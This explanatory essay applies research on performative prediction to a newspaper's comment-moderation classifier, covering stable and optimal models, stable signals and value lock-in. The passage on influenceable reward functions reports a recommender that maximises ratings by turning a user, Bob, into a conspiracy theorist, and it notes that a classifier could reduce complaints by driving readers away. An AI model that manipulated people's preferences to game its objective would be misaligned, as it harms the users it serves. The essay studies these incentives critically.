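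*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper's framework, each model θ produces its own data distribution D(θ), and the model's *performative risk* is its average loss on that distribution.

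A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produced gives the same model again. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics can describe moderators who see the classifier's score. Let x be +1 for one kind of comment and −1 for another. The classifier's score is ½ + θx, and moderators reject the comment with probability

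½ + μx + εθx

Here μ is the moderators' own leaning and ε is the classifier's influence. If both are 0.2 and loss is squared error, successive rounds of retraining from θ = 0 give 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that value, the classifier gives comments with x = +1 a score of 75%, and moderators reject exactly 75% of them. Without the classifier's influence, they would reject 70%.

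The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. This classifier gives the same comments a score of 83%, although moderators reject only 77%. Exaggeration lowers the average loss because it makes the verdicts more one-sided and so easier to predict. A newspaper that chooses the classifier with the lowest loss in use may therefore choose one that pushes its moderators towards extremes.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and curves upward strongly enough, and if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. Even when retraining converges, the classifier only matches verdicts it helped to produce.

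*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a classifier can be calibrated in a demanding sense and still have the highest possible performative risk. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often moderators reject comments, so that they reject, for example, 75% of the comments it scores at 75%. Suppose moderators reject each comment with exactly the probability the classifier gives. Every classifier is then calibrated, including one that scores every comment at 50% and has the largest possible squared error.

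Comparing old and new comments may not reveal the classifier's influence either. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies cases in which a prediction affects only the label. In these cases, P(X) stays the same and the classifier causes the concept shift.

### Recovering the moderators' own judgement

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more hopeful result for labels that partly depend on something the classifier doesn't affect. Suppose moderators reject a comment x with probability

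α · f*(x) + β · f(x)

where f(x) is the classifier's score and f*(x), the *stable signal*, is how often moderators would reject the comment unaided. Let α be 0.3 and β be 0.7, so the moderators mostly defer to the classifier. If they would reject a certain comment 10% of the time unaided and the classifier's score is 80%, retraining lowers the score to 59%, then 44%, and eventually 10%. Even a fairly weak independent judgement therefore corrects the classifier in the end.

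When β is 1 or more, plain retraining no longer converges. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on large predictions makes it converge again, to a multiple of the stable signal. The newspaper could also estimate β from three successive models. In the example, the score falls by 21 points and then by 14.7, so the estimate is 14.7/21, or 0.7.

This estimate assumes f* stays the same. Hardt shows that if the signal or the strength of the influence changes between rounds, the ratio no longer isolates β. The newspaper then can't tell from the successive scores how much of a change came from the classifier and how much from a new norm.

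The original framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. But readers who left because of a bad classifier may not come back when the newspaper corrects it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) criticises this research for treating influence as a technical problem, and recommends continuous work by institutions rather than a search for a stable point. For the newspaper, that could mean asking former readers why they left.

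### Preferences that a system can influence

A system that plans several steps ahead can score better by changing people's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy recommendation at −100, but once influenced he rates each later one at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time, it scores higher by influencing him as long as it makes at least three conspiracy recommendations.

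"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives for AI systems that can influence people's preferences, and three of them resemble positions on changing norms. Maximising people's ratings as they give them resembles following the present community, and gives the system a reason to influence the people it serves. Using only a person's initial preferences resembles a fixed standard. If a user starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will even try to convert him back if he changes his mind. Using a "privileged" set of preferences, such as extrapolated volition, requires somebody to choose the right set. Even then, the system may make people unhappy, for example by pushing an aspiring poet into a life he comes to hate.

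The other objectives also have flaws. The most cautious allows the system to influence people only if the overall result is at least as good as inaction according to every preference they might come to have. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies.

Carroll and colleagues point out that adding people's preferences to the description of the situation doesn't settle which preferences should count. Similarly, adding the norm to a classifier's input doesn't settle which norm it should follow. Carroll and colleagues also show that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the same influence seem desirable, so the structure alone may not determine the right answer.

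A classifier that only labels comments has fewer ways to influence people than a recommender or a chatbot. But a newspaper could create a similar incentive by choosing the classifier that gets the fewest complaints over a year, since a classifier could also reduce complaints by driving away the readers who make them.

### Lock-in

*Value lock-in* occurs when a set of values becomes dominant and hard to change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model how personal AI assistants might contribute to it. Each user's values move towards the assistant's record of them with strength α, and towards the values that suit current conditions with strength w. The assistant updates its record at rate λ. If conditions change steadily, a single user's values lag behind by

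(α + λ) / (λw) steps

At the paper's default settings of α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant has no influence. More frequent updating shortens the lag, to 24 steps at λ = 0.5, but in this model it never removes all of the extra lag. The distance between the user's values and the assistant's record doesn't depend on α, so a more influential assistant doesn't produce a larger mismatch that could warn the user.

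In this model, the values that suit current conditions are not necessarily right. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical prescriptions and that resisting some social processes can be a moral necessity. In Germany in 1935, for example, a long lag in adopting the new norms would have been good.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group that is trying to estimate an unknown quantity. One language model learns from N − 1 users, and each user learns from the model. The users treat its answers as independent evidence, although those answers partly repeat what they told it, so everyone counts the same evidence several times. If the model gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁ and users give the model's a weight of λ₂, the group becomes confident of a false value whenever

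(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. Below the threshold, beliefs converge on the truth. The model assumes there is a true value, so it applies most directly to the second target, what is in fact acceptable. If the norm is whatever the community believes, the community can still become locked in, but it can't be mistaken about the norm.

They also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a language model played members of the public and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their own opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about human readers, because language models may defer more readily than people do.

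Their data on real users come from 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models. Over time, the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages became less diverse in conversations with GPT-4 and more diverse in those with GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after all three of the model updates they could study. They also analysed individual heavy users and found a negative effect on all six measures of diversity, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, say they don't know why diversity fell, and recommend randomised trials.

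A newspaper could run a small trial of its own. Moderators could judge a random sample of comments without seeing the classifier's score, which would show how far the score influences their verdicts. To measure the classifier's effect on readers, the newspaper could show a random group of them the comments it would have removed, then survey both groups after six months, including people who had stopped reading. The survey would underestimate the effect if readers in the two groups talked to each other about what they had seen.
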